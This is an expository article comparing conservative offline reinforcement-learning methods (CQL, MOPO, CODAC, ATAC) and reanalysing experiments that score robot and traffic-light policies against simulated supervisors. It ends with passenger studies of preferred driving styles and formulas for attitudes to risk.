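$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\big|\tau - \mathbf{1}\{Q(s,a)<V(s)\}\big|\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\Big]$$

With τ = 0.5, V is the average value of the recorded actions. A higher τ gives more weight to the actions that did better than V, so V moves towards the value of the best recorded action. In the example, V is 16.3 at τ = 0.7, 17.1 at τ = 0.9 and 19.8 at τ = 0.99. Rare successes therefore raise V more when τ is high, even if they were due to luck.

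Jackson and colleagues compared ten methods on nine datasets covering walking robots, a robotic hand, a kitchen and mazes. ReBRAC and IQL were the strongest overall, but each did worse than other methods on some datasets. They then replaced the plain copying term in ReBRAC with weighted copying. The combination did better than ReBRAC on six of the nine datasets, however many test episodes they allowed for choosing the settings, and consistently worse on only one. Keeping a policy equally close to every recorded action, good or bad, apparently reduces reward somewhat.

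### Lowering the Q-values of rare actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) leaves the policy free to choose the action with the highest Q-value, but changes the Q-values. For discrete actions, it minimises

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\textstyle\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big) + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[(Q(s,a)-\text{target})^2\big]$$

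The first term lowers the Q-values in each state, especially the highest ones. The second raises the Q-values of the recorded actions. An action that is common in the log keeps roughly the same Q-value, while a rare action with a high Q-value ends up with a lower one. A larger α makes the constraint stricter.

Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani (2021), in *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, give the size of this effect for a problem with finitely many states and actions. If μ(a|s) is the probability that the penalty assigns to an action, each update lowers the action's value by

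$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\cdot\frac{\mu(a\mid s)-f(a\mid s)}{f(a\mid s)}$$

If μ gives the earlier cautious and bold actions a probability of one half each, one CQL update with α = 0.2 lowers the bold action's value from 21 to 19.4 and leaves the cautious one's at about 16, so the policy still chooses the bold action. With α = 1, the bold action's value falls to 13.2 and the cautious one's rises slightly to 16.2. The choice changes at an α of about 0.62. CQL followed by a simple maximum switches actions all at once, whereas weighted imitation shifts the proportions gradually.

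Ma and colleagues prove that with a large enough α, the estimates will very probably lie below the true values. The more often each action appears in the log, the smaller α can be. However, the proof assumes that every available action appears at least occasionally in each recorded state, which is rarely true of real logs.

They also tested their own method, CODAC, with and without a penalty of this kind. On three D4RL datasets that mix half-trained and expert behaviour, the returns were 93.6, 111.9 and 111.3 with the penalty, and 12.1, 25.8 and 5.9 without it. The two versions differ only in the penalty, so this is cleaner evidence that the constraint matters than Fujimoto and colleagues' comparison of BCQ with DDPG.

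The lowered values predict returns poorly. On data from the half-trained walker, CQL predicted a return of 53 from states where its policy earned 247. Overestimates can be far larger. ORAAC, which relies on imitation to stay near the data, predicted a return of about 770,000 on a more varied walker dataset and earned 118.

CQL is also sensitive and complicated to run. Jackson and colleagues left it out of their combined algorithm because they judged that its performance did not justify its complexity.

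### Charging for uncertainty in a model

MOPO, short for model-based offline policy optimisation, first trains several models on the log to predict the next state and reward. It then trains the policy on simulated experience from those models, with the reward

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \bar r(s,a) - \eta\,\sigma(s,a)$$

where r̄ is the models' average predicted reward and σ is the standard deviation of their predictions of how the state will change. A larger η is stricter here, although Jackson and colleagues use the same letter in weighted imitation for a setting that makes the policy bolder.

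Suppose five models predict that 12, 14, 20, 31 and 38 cars will be waiting at the junction after an unusually long green light, an average of 23 with a standard deviation of 10. For an ordinary green, they all predict about 25 cars, with a standard deviation of 0.6. If the reward is 1 minus 0.01 for each waiting car, the long green has the higher predicted reward, 0.77 against 0.75. Subtracting η times the standard deviation, with η set to 0.01, lowers these rewards to 0.67 and about 0.74, so the policy keeps the ordinary green.

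This method can choose an action that isn't in the data if the models agree about it, which gives it more room to improve on the log. But the models all learn from the same log, so they can make the same mistake. For example, if all five wrongly forecast 12 cars, the penalty is zero.

In the benchmark results that Ma and colleagues collected, MOPO scored higher than CQL on the training records of all three robots, which contained highly varied behaviour. On the hopper's records, for example, MOPO scored 67.5 and CQL 48.6. But on hopper data from one half-trained and one expert policy, MOPO scored 23.7 and CQL 111.0. Models probably need varied data to predict well away from the usual behaviour.

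MOPO and two related methods did badly when Jackson and colleagues tested them on tasks other than robot walking. None ranked higher than sixth out of ten, and all did worse than plain copying. The models do not fully explain these results, because when Jackson and colleagues kept MOPO's models but trained the policy with ReBRAC, the result beat the other model-based methods on six of the nine datasets and tied with MOPO on the rest. Even these results slightly overstate how well the approach would work in practice, because the methods used the environment's own rule for when an episode ends, which an operator with only a log would not have.

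### Limiting a measured harm

The constraints so far keep the policy near the data, which is the first sense of caution. The second sense, keeping a recorded cost under a limit κ, needs a different constraint, which is stricter when κ is smaller. Many algorithms turn the limit into a penalty λ on each unit of cost. They raise λ while the estimated cost is above κ and lower it when the estimate is below κ, so the designer can state the acceptable amount of harm without guessing how heavily to penalize it.

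However, the limit applies to the *estimated* cost, which for an action outside the data is as much a guess as its Q-value. A policy that maximises reward under the limit will tend to find actions whose estimated cost is too low, so offline versions usually keep the policy near the data as well.

Even so, the specialised methods often exceed the cost limit. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* lists results for 16 tasks in which a simulated robot must move around without incurring costs. On nine of them, the best specialised method exceeded the allowed cost, by up to two and a half times.

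### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

CODAC, Ma and colleagues' method, is cautious in both the first sense and the third, the dislike of variable outcomes. It learns the whole range of returns that might follow an action. It lowers that range for rare actions, much as CQL lowers a single Q-value, and then picks the policy with the best average over the worst tenth of outcomes. The designer can adjust the two kinds of caution separately by changing the strength of the penalty and the fraction of bad outcomes.

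Ma and colleagues tested CODAC on a simulated point that had to reach a goal quickly. Crossing a marked region on the way carried a small chance of a high cost. The data came from the training of an agent that cared only about average return and often took the short cut. They counted the time steps that each learned policy spent in the region over 100 test episodes:

| Method | Median return | Average of worst tenth | Steps in risky region |
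|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that produced the data | −3.82 | −49.9 | 94 |
| CQL | −4.18 | −43.4 | 93.4 |
| ORAAC (imitation, weighs bad outcomes) | −4.55 | −64.1 | 138.7 |
| CODAC, average return | −4.05 | −52.0 | 108.3 |
| CODAC, worst tenth | −4.89 | −14.7 | 0 |

The last version avoided the region completely, although Ma and colleagues report that the data contained no such behaviour. It presumably combined recorded steps into a new route. The typical trip was slightly slower, but the average return still improved because the rare disasters disappeared. On a harder version of the task with a four-legged robot, weighing the worst tenth cut the steps in the region from 936 to 348, and the average return fell a little.

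Training a policy to raise the average of its worst tenth of outcomes can be unstable, because few recorded outcomes fall in that tenth and estimates of the average are noisy. On one walker dataset, the version of CODAC trained to raise this average scored lower on it (902) than the version trained without that goal (1,159).

### How pessimism can produce safe behaviour from a wrong reward

A policy that merely stays near the data is sometimes safe and effective, even if the rewards in the log are wrong. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports results for about 16,000 policies, many of them trained on data in which every reward was replaced with zero, a random number, or the negative of the true reward.

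If a hopping robot's reward is negated, it loses a point for every step it stays upright. With a discount factor of 0.99, hopping forever is worth −100, so falling over seems better because it stops the losses. But if the log contains no falls and pessimistic training assigns unrecorded states a value of −200, falling looks worse than hopping, so the policy keeps hopping.

The general result is that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves

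$$\max_\pi\; V^{\pi}_{\tilde r}\quad\text{subject to}\quad V^{\pi}_{c}\le 0$$

where V is the expected discounted total of the quantity in its subscript, r̃ is the recorded reward, right or wrong, and c equals one for any state and action that the log never shows and zero otherwise. The constraint means that the policy must not leave the data at any point in its course. This is the same kind of problem as the cost limit above, except that nobody has recorded a cost and the learner treats unfamiliarity as the harm. The proof covers several pessimistic algorithms, MOPO among them. It assumes that the log covers everything the best policy would do.

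Staying within the data helps only if the data have what the researchers call *positive bias*, meaning that every policy that is nearly optimal for the constrained problem also earns nearly the best true return. The reward used in training then hardly matters, because the constraint has already excluded the bad policies.

Data from an ideal expert meet this condition, because a policy can stay within them only by doing what the expert did. Mediocre data can meet it too, if bad episodes end early. In one example, an agent on a small grid should reach a key and avoid lava. Recordings stop when the agent touches lava, but effectively continue for ever when it reaches the key. A pessimistic learner favours courses of action that last a long time in the data, so it heads for the key under all three wrong rewards, whereas a policy that copies the same recordings fails.

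The following scores come from ATAC, one of the algorithms that the proof covers:

| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | Plain copying | True reward | Zero reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, half-trained | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, training record | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 48.1 |
| Running robot, half-trained and expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 41.0 |
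| Running robot, expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On the first dataset, the policies trained on wrong rewards beat both the recorded behaviour and the policy trained on the true reward. They also stayed upright for almost all of the 1,000 steps allowed, while episodes in the data lasted 457 on average. The true reward made a large difference on the hopper's training record, which contains many ways of staying upright. It also mattered on the mixed running data, where every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so length doesn't indicate quality.

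More varied data can contain a better policy, but they also leave more bad policies within the constraint, and the learner depends on the reward to tell good policies from bad ones.

The effect is not entirely automatic, because it depends partly on two choices in the experiments. The researchers deleted the recorded falls from the hopper and walker data before training with wrong rewards. If the falls had stayed in, a policy could have fallen without leaving the data. The researchers also chose the degree of pessimism separately for each dataset and each wrong reward by running the policies and comparing their true scores, which an operator who had only a wrong reward could not do.

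For a related reason, CQL's collapse on the half-trained walker data does not by itself show that it is extremely sensitive to the reward. Its score fell from 81.4 with the true reward to 2.0 with zero reward, but it also scored only 2.1 with the true reward when the falls were deleted. Deleting the falls was enough to cause the collapse, possibly because it made training unstable.

The same idea gives a simple way to train for safety. On the 16 tasks with recorded costs, the researchers deleted every entry with a cost and trained ATAC on the rest, with no explicit limit. ATAC stayed within the allowed cost on nine tasks, while the best specialised method for each task did so on seven. This comparison is rough, because the specialised methods had to meet several different cost limits. On the four tasks where the robot has to circle, ATAC's costs were about three to six times the limit. Deleting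 dangerous entries helps only if the remaining data still contain a safe way to do the task and the learner can find it.

### When the recorded behaviour was reckless

These methods don't distinguish familiar actions from safe ones. In the test with the risky region, CQL spent 93.4 steps there, almost exactly as many as the agent that produced the data. ORAAC spent more, even though its objective gives extra weight to bad outcomes, because it also had to imitate an agent that took the shortcut. If the data are reckless, keeping a policy close to them makes it reckless too, and a stronger constraint makes it resemble them more closely.

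*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* warns of the same problem on theoretical grounds. If the bias in the data runs against what the user wants, even the correct reward will not produce the right behaviour. It gives gender and racial bias as examples that new reward labels cannot easily correct. A reward can only rank the policies that the constraint permits, so if every recorded decision treats one group badly, none of those policies will treat it well.

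The decisions recorded in a single log can also protect against one hazard but not another. In the sepsis records, clinicians rarely made abrupt changes in vasopressor dose but often left very low blood pressure untreated, sometimes for good reason. A policy kept close to those decisions would also avoid abrupt changes, but it would withhold treatment about as often as the clinicians did, whether or not their reasons applied to the current patient.

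## A worked example: twenty trained models and supervisors of different strictness

Li and colleagues tested their claim on four tasks. On each, they trained CQL, which lowers the Q-values of rare actions, at five constraint strengths. They published the environment return, disagreement count and online score of all twenty policies. These figures show how much the constraint reduced reward and which policy a stricter or more lenient supervisor would have preferred.

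### The tasks, the data and the supervisors

Three of the tasks use simulated robots: the two-legged runner HalfCheetah, the one-legged Hopper, and the two-legged walker Walker2d. Each run lasts up to 1,000 steps. At each step, the policy receives the robot's joint angles and velocities and sets the torque of its motors. The fourth task is the traffic light. Traffic Signal Control's *Data Description* lists five scenarios built from real vehicle movements at Hangzhou junctions with four approaches and separate lanes for going straight and turning left. Li and colleagues don't specify which scenario they used.

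The supervisors were trained programs. For each robot, Li and colleagues trained one by trial and error for a million steps with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard online algorithm. They used the full record of its training, including its clumsy first attempts, as the offline data. For the traffic light, they trained a controller online and then had it generate 500,000 log entries while choosing a random phase 20 per cent of the time.

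They then trained CQL on each dataset with a penalty λ of 0, 1, 5, 10 or 100, where a larger λ is stricter. A λ of 0 removes the constraint and produces a reward-pursuing policy. They trained one policy per setting and averaged its results over 20 episodes.

On the robots, the supervisor disagrees when the squared distance between its torques and the policy's exceeds 0.09. According to Gymnasium's documentation, the *Hopper* robot has three torques, each between −1 and 1. A difference of just over 0.3 at one joint, or of 0.18 at all three, counts as a disagreement. On a robot with more joints, smaller differences at each joint add up to a disagreement, so the counts for different robots are not comparable.

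As in the junction example, the score's weights convert each disagreement into a loss of return, here 8.5 points on HalfCheetah, 3.5 on Hopper and 4 on Walker2d. The best policies gain roughly that much per step, so one disagreement cancels about one step's reward.

Each cell gives the return, the disagreement count and the published score:

| Task | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
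| HalfCheetah | 8,731 / 559 / 0.47 | 8,732 / 131 / 0.90 | 8,292 / 59 / 0.92 | 8,076 / 49 / 0.90 | 7,328 / 104 / 0.76 |
| Hopper | 39 / 22 / 0.00 | 3,450 / 266 / 0.72 | 3,387 / 193 / 0.77 | 3,309 / 299 / 0.65 | 3,312 / 303 / 0.64 |
| Walker2d | 3,640 / 699 / 0.21 | 4,106 / 328 / 0.70 | 3,726 / 695 / 0.24 | 3,767 / 302 / 0.64 | 3,667 / 360 / 0.56 |
| Traffic light | 835 / 1,641 / 0.01 | 908 / 320 / 0.75 | 906 / 457 / 0.68 | 913 / 270 / 0.78 | 918 / 262 / 0.79 |

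### What dropping the penalty gained

The reward-pursuing policy had the lowest score in all four tasks, as the claim predicts, but for different reasons.

HalfCheetah comes closest to Li and colleagues' account. Without a penalty, the policy earned 8,731 points and drew 559 disagreements from the supervisor. With the lightest penalty, λ = 1, it earned effectively the same reward, 8,732 points, but drew only 131 disagreements, about three-quarters fewer. According to Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah* documentation, these episodes never end early, so the supervisor disagreed with 56 per cent of the actions without the penalty and 13 per cent with it.

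The unpenalised Hopper policy failed, earning 39 points while every penalised version earned more than 3,300. Its 22 disagreements were the fewest of any Hopper policy, so its low score comes mainly from lost reward rather than the supervisor's objections.

On Walker2d, the unpenalised policy had the lowest return and the most disagreements, although the policy at λ = 5 was nearly as bad. The unpenalised traffic controller was also worst on both measures, with more than three times as many disagreements as any other controller. This happened even though the log contained about 100,000 randomly chosen phases, which should have given the learner some evidence about choices the supervisor would not make.

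Dropping the constraint did not increase reward in any of the four tasks. Li and colleagues' results therefore show no trade-off between high reward and risky behaviour when the choice is between no penalty and a light one. Their description of a policy that pursues reward and alarms its supervisor suggests that the supervisor does face such a trade-off.

A separate experiment suggests that the dilemma can occur. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, trained policies on the same three robots, using several kinds of data. One kind was the complete training record of an expert, much like the data that Li and colleagues used. On the D4RL scale, the average returns over four training runs were:

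| Robot | Plain copying | SAC, no penalty | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 62.9 | 86.8 | 76.9 |
| Hopper | 19.9 | 41.1 | 101.9 |
| Walker2d | 68.8 | 27.9 | 94.2 |

Here the unpenalised HalfCheetah policy earned about ten points more. But across all 18 datasets for these robots, the unpenalised method averaged 16.2 to CQL's 73.7 and scored higher on only three. The method probably benefits from a complete training record, which includes the results of many good and bad actions. Bad actions may also do less harm in HalfCheetah because they can't end the episode, whereas one fall ends the Hopper's.

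The four unpenalised Walker2d runs also had a standard deviation of 47.3 around their average of 27.9. One run near expert level and three near zero would produce roughly those figures. Li and colleagues trained only one unpenalised policy per task, so their Walker2d policy, which earned 89 per cent of the best return, may have been a lucky run and their Hopper policy an unlucky one.

### What stronger penalties cost

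The second part of the claim, that conservative policies may earn less, fits HalfCheetah well. Its return fell at every step from λ = 1 to λ = 100, by 16 per cent in total. On Hopper, it fell by only 4 per cent over the same range. On the traffic light, return rose slightly, from 908 to 918, and the strictest policy had both the highest return and the fewest disagreements.

The difference may come from how the data was produced. The traffic supervisor was already trained and chose at least 80 per cent of the logged phases, so a policy that stays close to that log will tend to perform well and agree with the supervisor. The HalfCheetah record mixes the supervisor's final behaviour with everything it did while learning. A strict penalty keeps the policy close to this mixture, including many actions the trained supervisor would no longer take.

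The disagreement counts are consistent with this explanation. On HalfCheetah, they fell from 131 to 49 as λ increased from 1 to 10, then rose to 104 at λ = 100, so beyond some point a stronger constraint did not bring the policy closer to the supervisor.

A very strong penalty may not even bring a policy closer to the data. In *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) varied the CQL penalty on a simulated task in which a robot manipulates two cubes. They measured how often the policy's actions fell outside the range typical of a policy that only copies the data. Such actions were rarest at a penalty of 2, but success at the task peaked at 10. Stronger penalties reduced success without keeping the actions closer to the data. Lin and colleagues suggest that an excessive penalty lowers all the Q-values together, so they no longer separate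 good actions from bad ones. This could also explain the HalfCheetah policy at λ = 100, but the published results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

The performance lost to conservatism also varies between tasks in other experiments. In *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a strong conservative penalty clearly reduced performance on two running tasks, again with a cheetah robot, but made little difference on a simple navigation task.

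Walker2d follows no steady pattern. Its disagreement count is 328 at λ = 1, 695 at λ = 5 and 302 at λ = 10. Some of the variation in its return is probably chance. When Li and colleagues later redeployed one of the low-scoring Walker2d policies, its ten-episode average return had a standard deviation of 325 points across repetitions. An average over 20 episodes would then have a standard error of about 230, and the four lower returns differ by much less than that, ranging from 3,640 to 3,767.

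The jump of several hundred disagreements is too large to explain by chance in the test episodes, but it might be due to chance in training. With only one policy per penalty, nobody can tell whether λ = 5 is a bad setting for Walker2d or whether that training run went badly. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) cites several earlier papers that found CQL extremely sensitive to the strength of its penalty, and its own tests on Walker2d show the same problem.

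The best single setting for all four tasks would have been λ = 1. Its score is within about 0.05 of the best in every task, while λ = 5 scores highest on HalfCheetah and Hopper but is 0.46 below the best on Walker2d. Most of the benefit came from having some penalty at all. The same value may not suit other systems, because the effect of a given λ depends on the size of the rewards.

### Changing the supervisor's strictness

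All these scores use a single fixed penalty per disagreement in each task. Readers can use the published returns and counts to recalculate the scores for a stricter or more lenient supervisor, provided that this supervisor would choose the same actions and differs only in how heavily they penalize a disagreement.

In HalfCheetah, raising λ from 1 to 5 lowers return by 440 points and avoids 72 disagreements, or 6.1 points for each one avoided. Raising λ from 5 to 10 lowers return by another 216 points and avoids only ten more, or 21.6 points each. A supervisor who would give up less than 6.1 points of return to avoid a disagreement should therefore prefer λ = 1, one who would give up between 6.1 and 21.6 should prefer λ = 5, and a stricter one should prefer λ = 10. If the weight on return stays at 1/8500, these limits correspond to weights of about 0.0007 and 0.0025 on each disagreement. Li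 and colleagues used 0.001, which lies between the two.

For example, a lenient supervisor who deducts 2 points would value the λ = 1 policy at 8,732 − 2 × 131 = 8,470 points and the λ = 5 policy at 8,174. A strict supervisor who deducts 30 points would value them at 4,802 and 6,522, and the λ = 10 policy at 6,606.

The same calculation for all four tasks gives:

| Task | Charge used by Li and colleagues | Best policy at other charges |
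|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 8.5 points | λ = 1 below 6.1; λ = 5 from 6.1 to 21.6; λ = 10 above |
| Hopper | 3.5 points | λ = 1 below 0.9; λ = 5 from 0.9 to 19.6; λ = 0 above |
| Walker2d | 4 points | λ = 1 below 13; λ = 10 above |
| Traffic light | 0.56 points (as stated) | λ = 100 at any charge |

The limits are only as precise as the counts used to calculate them. The upper limit for HalfCheetah is based on a difference of ten disagreements per episode. If the true difference were five, the limit would double to about 43 points.

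On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, stricter supervisors prefer stronger penalties. On the traffic light, strictness makes no difference because one policy is best on both measures. Leniency never favours the reward-pursuing policy. Even a supervisor who ignores disagreements and looks only at return would choose a penalised policy in three tasks and be indifferent between λ = 0 and λ = 1 on HalfCheetah.

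A supervisor interested only in reward comes close to the "radical" expert of the original claim, who was supposed to dislike conservative policies. Li and colleagues never tested such an expert. The recalculation partly supports their claim, because this supervisor would reject the strictest HalfCheetah policy, which gives up 16 per cent of the return. But the same supervisor would choose the strictest traffic controller.

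The recalculation doesn't apply to a supervisor with bolder habits, like the one in the junction example, because the published counts compare each policy with one particular program. A supervisor who tolerated larger differences in torque would also require new counts, and the order of the policies might change.

Li and colleagues state a weight of 1/1800 for each disagreement, but their traffic scores don't match it. That weight would give the unpenalised controller a score of −0.08, and they report 0.01. All five published scores in the penalty comparison match a weight of 1/2000. In their fine-tuning experiment, a controller with the same return and disagreement count as the one at λ = 5 scores 0.45, which matches a weight of 1/1000, instead of 0.68. The ranking in the penalty comparison is the same under all three weights, but the example shows how much a score can change with the weight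 when the policy's behaviour stays the same.

### How a fallen robot can score best

For Hopper, the recalculation absurdly ranks the collapsed policy best of the five once the charge exceeds 19.6 points (a weight of about 0.0056). At 20 points, the collapsed policy scores 39 − 20 × 22 = −401, while the policy at λ = 5 scores 3,387 − 20 × 193 = −473, and both would lose to a policy that fell over on its first step.

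The likely cause is the length of the episodes. A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, and the robot earns one point for each step it stays upright, plus more for moving forward. With a return of 39, it could not have lasted much more than 39 steps unless it was moving backwards. The supervisor therefore saw few actions, and it disagreed with more than half of them. It disagreed with the λ = 5 policy 193 times, which would be about 19 per cent of that policy's actions if it completed the full 1,000 steps.

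Using the share of contested actions instead of their number would remove this advantage. So would counting every step lost to a fall as a disagreement, which would raise the collapsed policy's count from 22 to at least 983. The flaw doesn't change which policy scores best at the penalty Li and colleagues chose, but for a very risk-averse supervisor, the score would favour the one Hopper policy that falls over almost at once.

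HalfCheetah avoids the problem because all its episodes have the same length. The Walker2d counts may be partly distorted in the same way, since a walker can fall too and Li and colleagues don't report episode lengths. The length of a traffic episode is also unclear. Traffic Signal Control's *Benchmark dataset* includes a Hangzhou scenario that covers one junction for 3,600 seconds, but we can't convert 1,641 disagreements into a share of decisions without knowing which scenario was used and how often the controller acted.

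One disagreement can also lead to many more. If a policy departs from the supervisor's choice once and ends up in an unusual state, the supervisor may disagree with the next fifty actions as well. The policy kept control throughout these evaluations, but a human operator might have corrected the first departure and prevented the later disagreements.

### Programs in place of people

Researchers commonly use a trained program as the supervisor. The usual reasons, given in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), are that experiments with people take a long time and vary a great deal between trials. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025), the simulated supervisor takes over whenever the robot chooses an action that the supervisor would have been very unlikely to choose. Li and colleagues use a similar rule.

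The supervisor in this design was unusually easy to satisfy. It learned from the same environment reward as the policies it judged, so it shared any omission in that reward and had no separate criterion for safety. It also produced the data, so policies that stayed close to the data usually stayed close to the supervisor's own behaviour. This gave the conservative policies an advantage they would not always have, because in an ordinary deployment the supervisor may disapprove of the logged behaviour.

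People may also object for different reasons. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight participants supervised a simulated robot arm and could take control when they wished. They stepped in when the robot had stopped making progress, and the quality of its current action was nearly the same whether or not they stepped in. In some corrections, they switched the robot to another workable approach, such as gripping an object from the other side, rather than fixing a fault.

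The choice of simulated supervisor affected how the learning methods ranked. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six methods by their success with real people. A simulated supervisor that responded to stalled progress reproduced this ranking exactly, while one that responded to poor individual actions matched it less well. However, they had tuned the first supervisor on human data and compared only six methods, so the exact match probably overstates its accuracy.

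A person watching for progress would have little reason to interrupt the reward-pursuing HalfCheetah policy, which earned as much as any other, but would reject the reward-pursuing Hopper policy as soon as it fell. The disagreement count suggests the opposite, because the HalfCheetah policy drew 559 objections and the Hopper policy drew 22.

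## How people differ in the risk they accept

The supervisors in Li and colleagues' experiments were programs, each with a fixed penalty per disagreement. Researchers can study real people's preferences with automated cars, by driving a passenger along the same road in several styles and asking which one the passenger likes. These experiments suggest that most passengers want an automated car to drive more cautiously than they do. If so, a policy that stays close to a person's own driving could take more risk than that person wants as a passenger.

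### How people like a car to drive

Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, had 15 students drive a simulated route. In a later session, they rode as passengers through some of the same traffic situations, driven in four styles: their own recorded driving, another student's, an aggressive style and a defensive one. The researchers didn't tell the students that one style was their own, and changed the scenery and smoothed the steering to disguise it.

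On average, the students preferred a more defensive driving style than their own. On each task, 80 to 93 per cent preferred the style they thought was most like their own, but 46 to 67 per cent were wrong about which style that was. The correlation between how defensive they believed they were and how defensively they had driven was only 0.40.

The statistical test treated each student's ratings on four tasks as separate observations, which makes the result look more certain than a sample of 15 people can support. The preference also varied with the task. In the task of changing lanes behind a slowing car, several students had left more room than the defensive style did, and the average choice was bolder than their own driving.

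Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, ran a larger test in Germany with a motion simulator. Of 42 participants, ten stopped because of motion sickness. The other 32 rode a five-kilometre country road in dry and rainy weather. The researchers took the settings for a passive style from the gentle end of the range measured in real drivers, and those for a sportive style from the bold end. A third style kept to the centre of the lane, and a fourth replayed the participant's own steering, which the researchers had secretly recorded.

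| Style | Comfort (out of 10) | Trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | 8.40 | 3.95 |
| Centre of the lane | 7.92 | 3.89 |
| Replay of own driving | 7.06 | 3.55 |
| Sportive | 5.80 | 3.04 |

A replay of the passenger's own driving is what a perfectly conservative policy would produce if all its data came from that passenger. Participants found the replay less comfortable than the passive style and trusted it less.

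Boldness may not fully explain these preferences. Most participants had rarely or never driven in a simulator, so some replays of their driving probably included clumsy steering. The passive style also moved about 20 centimetres away from oncoming trucks, while the sportive style barely moved, so passengers may have liked the response to traffic as much as the gentle cornering. Haselberger and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies had mixed results on whether people prefer their own style, though many found a preference for gentler driving.

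The "radical" supervisor who dislikes conservative policies therefore seems to be in the minority among passengers. Basu and colleagues connect their result to an older finding that people prefer lower speeds when someone else has control. Radical supervisors may be more common among people who aren't inside the machine, such as a traffic engineer watching a junction from an office. Passengers also disagreed more about bold driving. The standard deviation of comfort ratings was 2.4 for the sportive style and 1.4 for the passive one.

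### Stated attitudes, choices and experience

Asking people how they drive reveals little about which policy they will accept. Haselberger and colleagues compared answers to a standard questionnaire on driving habits with the ratings of the rides, and the correlations they report are all below 0.3 in absolute value. People who described their own driving as risky did not find the rides significantly more comfortable than other participants did. *I don't like things where I do not have control* (2025) found that participants' errors and risk-taking at the wheel had no effect on their attitudes to automated cars.

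Passengers' behavior agrees better with their ratings. Haselberger and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people took over from automated cars more often when the cars drove aggressively, because they felt uncomfortable, anxious or worried about safety.

The same person's tolerance also changes with the situation. Comfort in the sportive style fell from 6.25 in dry weather to 5.34 in rain. In *I don't like things where I do not have control*, people's trust in the car stayed fairly stable across scenarios, but how much autonomy they would allow it depended heavily on the scenario. A single fixed penalty per disagreement cannot represent a supervisor whose tolerance changes in this way.

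People's tolerance for risk also changes with experience. *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025) varied both what participants believed about the risks of automated cars and how well the car then drove. Those beliefs affected trust before the drive but had no significant direct effect afterwards, while errors by the car lowered trust substantially. The drive was short, which may have favoured fresh impressions over earlier beliefs.

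Haselberger and colleagues suggest that people may accept bolder driving as they come to trust the technology. Their experiment couldn't test this, because all the rides together took about two hours.

### Writing an attitude to risk as a formula

To train or choose a policy for a particular person, a developer has to express that person's attitude to risk in numbers. Suppose a cautious controller at the junction saves each driver six seconds every day compared with the old timetable. A bold controller saves 12 seconds on 95 per cent of days, but on the other 5 per cent it causes a jam that delays each driver by 48 seconds.

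Expected value weights each outcome by its probability. By this measure, the bold controller is better because it saves an average of 0.95 × 12 − 0.05 × 48 = 9 seconds, while the cautious controller saves six. Conditional value at risk, applied here to the worst tenth of days, favors the cautious controller. For the bold controller, half of those days are jams and half are ordinary, so it loses an average of 18 seconds, while the cautious controller still saves six.

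Prospect theory comes from behavioural economics and describes how people tend to choose, whether or not they choose well. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, summarise its main principles. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, each additional gain matters less than the one before, and a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. The theory also holds that people give small probabilities too much weight. In its usual form, an outcome *x* and a probability *p* count as

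$$v(x)=\begin{cases}x^{0.88} & \text{if } x\ge 0\\ -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} & \text{if } x<0\end{cases}\qquad w(p)=\frac{p^{c}}{\big(p^{c}+(1-p)^{c}\big)^{1/c}}$$

Tversky and Kahneman, the psychologists behind the theory, estimated these typical values in 1992, with c = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 5 per cent chance of a loss counts as about 11 per cent, and a 95 per cent chance of a gain as about 79 per cent. With the old timetable as the reference point, the bold controller is worth 0.79 × 8.9 − 0.11 × 67.9, or about −0.5, and the cautious one is worth 4.8.

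| Measure | Bold controller | Cautious controller | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected seconds saved | 9 | 6 | Bold |
| Average of worst tenth, in seconds | −18 | 6 | Cautious |
| Prospect theory, compared with the old timetable | −0.5 | 4.8 | Cautious |
| Prospect theory, compared with the bold controller's ordinary day | −9.2 | −10.9 | Bold |

The last row describes a supervisor who has worked with the bold controller for months and has come to expect the 12 seconds. For this supervisor, the cautious controller means a sure loss of six seconds, while the bold one carries only a small chance of losing 60. The supervisor now prefers the bold controller, although only the reference point in the formula has changed. Familiarity could turn a risk-averse supervisor into a radical one this way, but the driving experiments did not test for this effect.

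### Inferring the attitude from choices

Developers can estimate such numbers by offering people choices. In a simpler model, a person uses the true probabilities and weighs each second lost *m* times as heavily as a second gained. The bold controller is worth 11.4 − 2.4*m* and the cautious one 6, so someone who chooses the cautious controller must have an *m* above 2.25. If the same person chooses the bold controller when each jam wastes only 24 seconds, *m* must be below 4.5. More choices narrow the range further.

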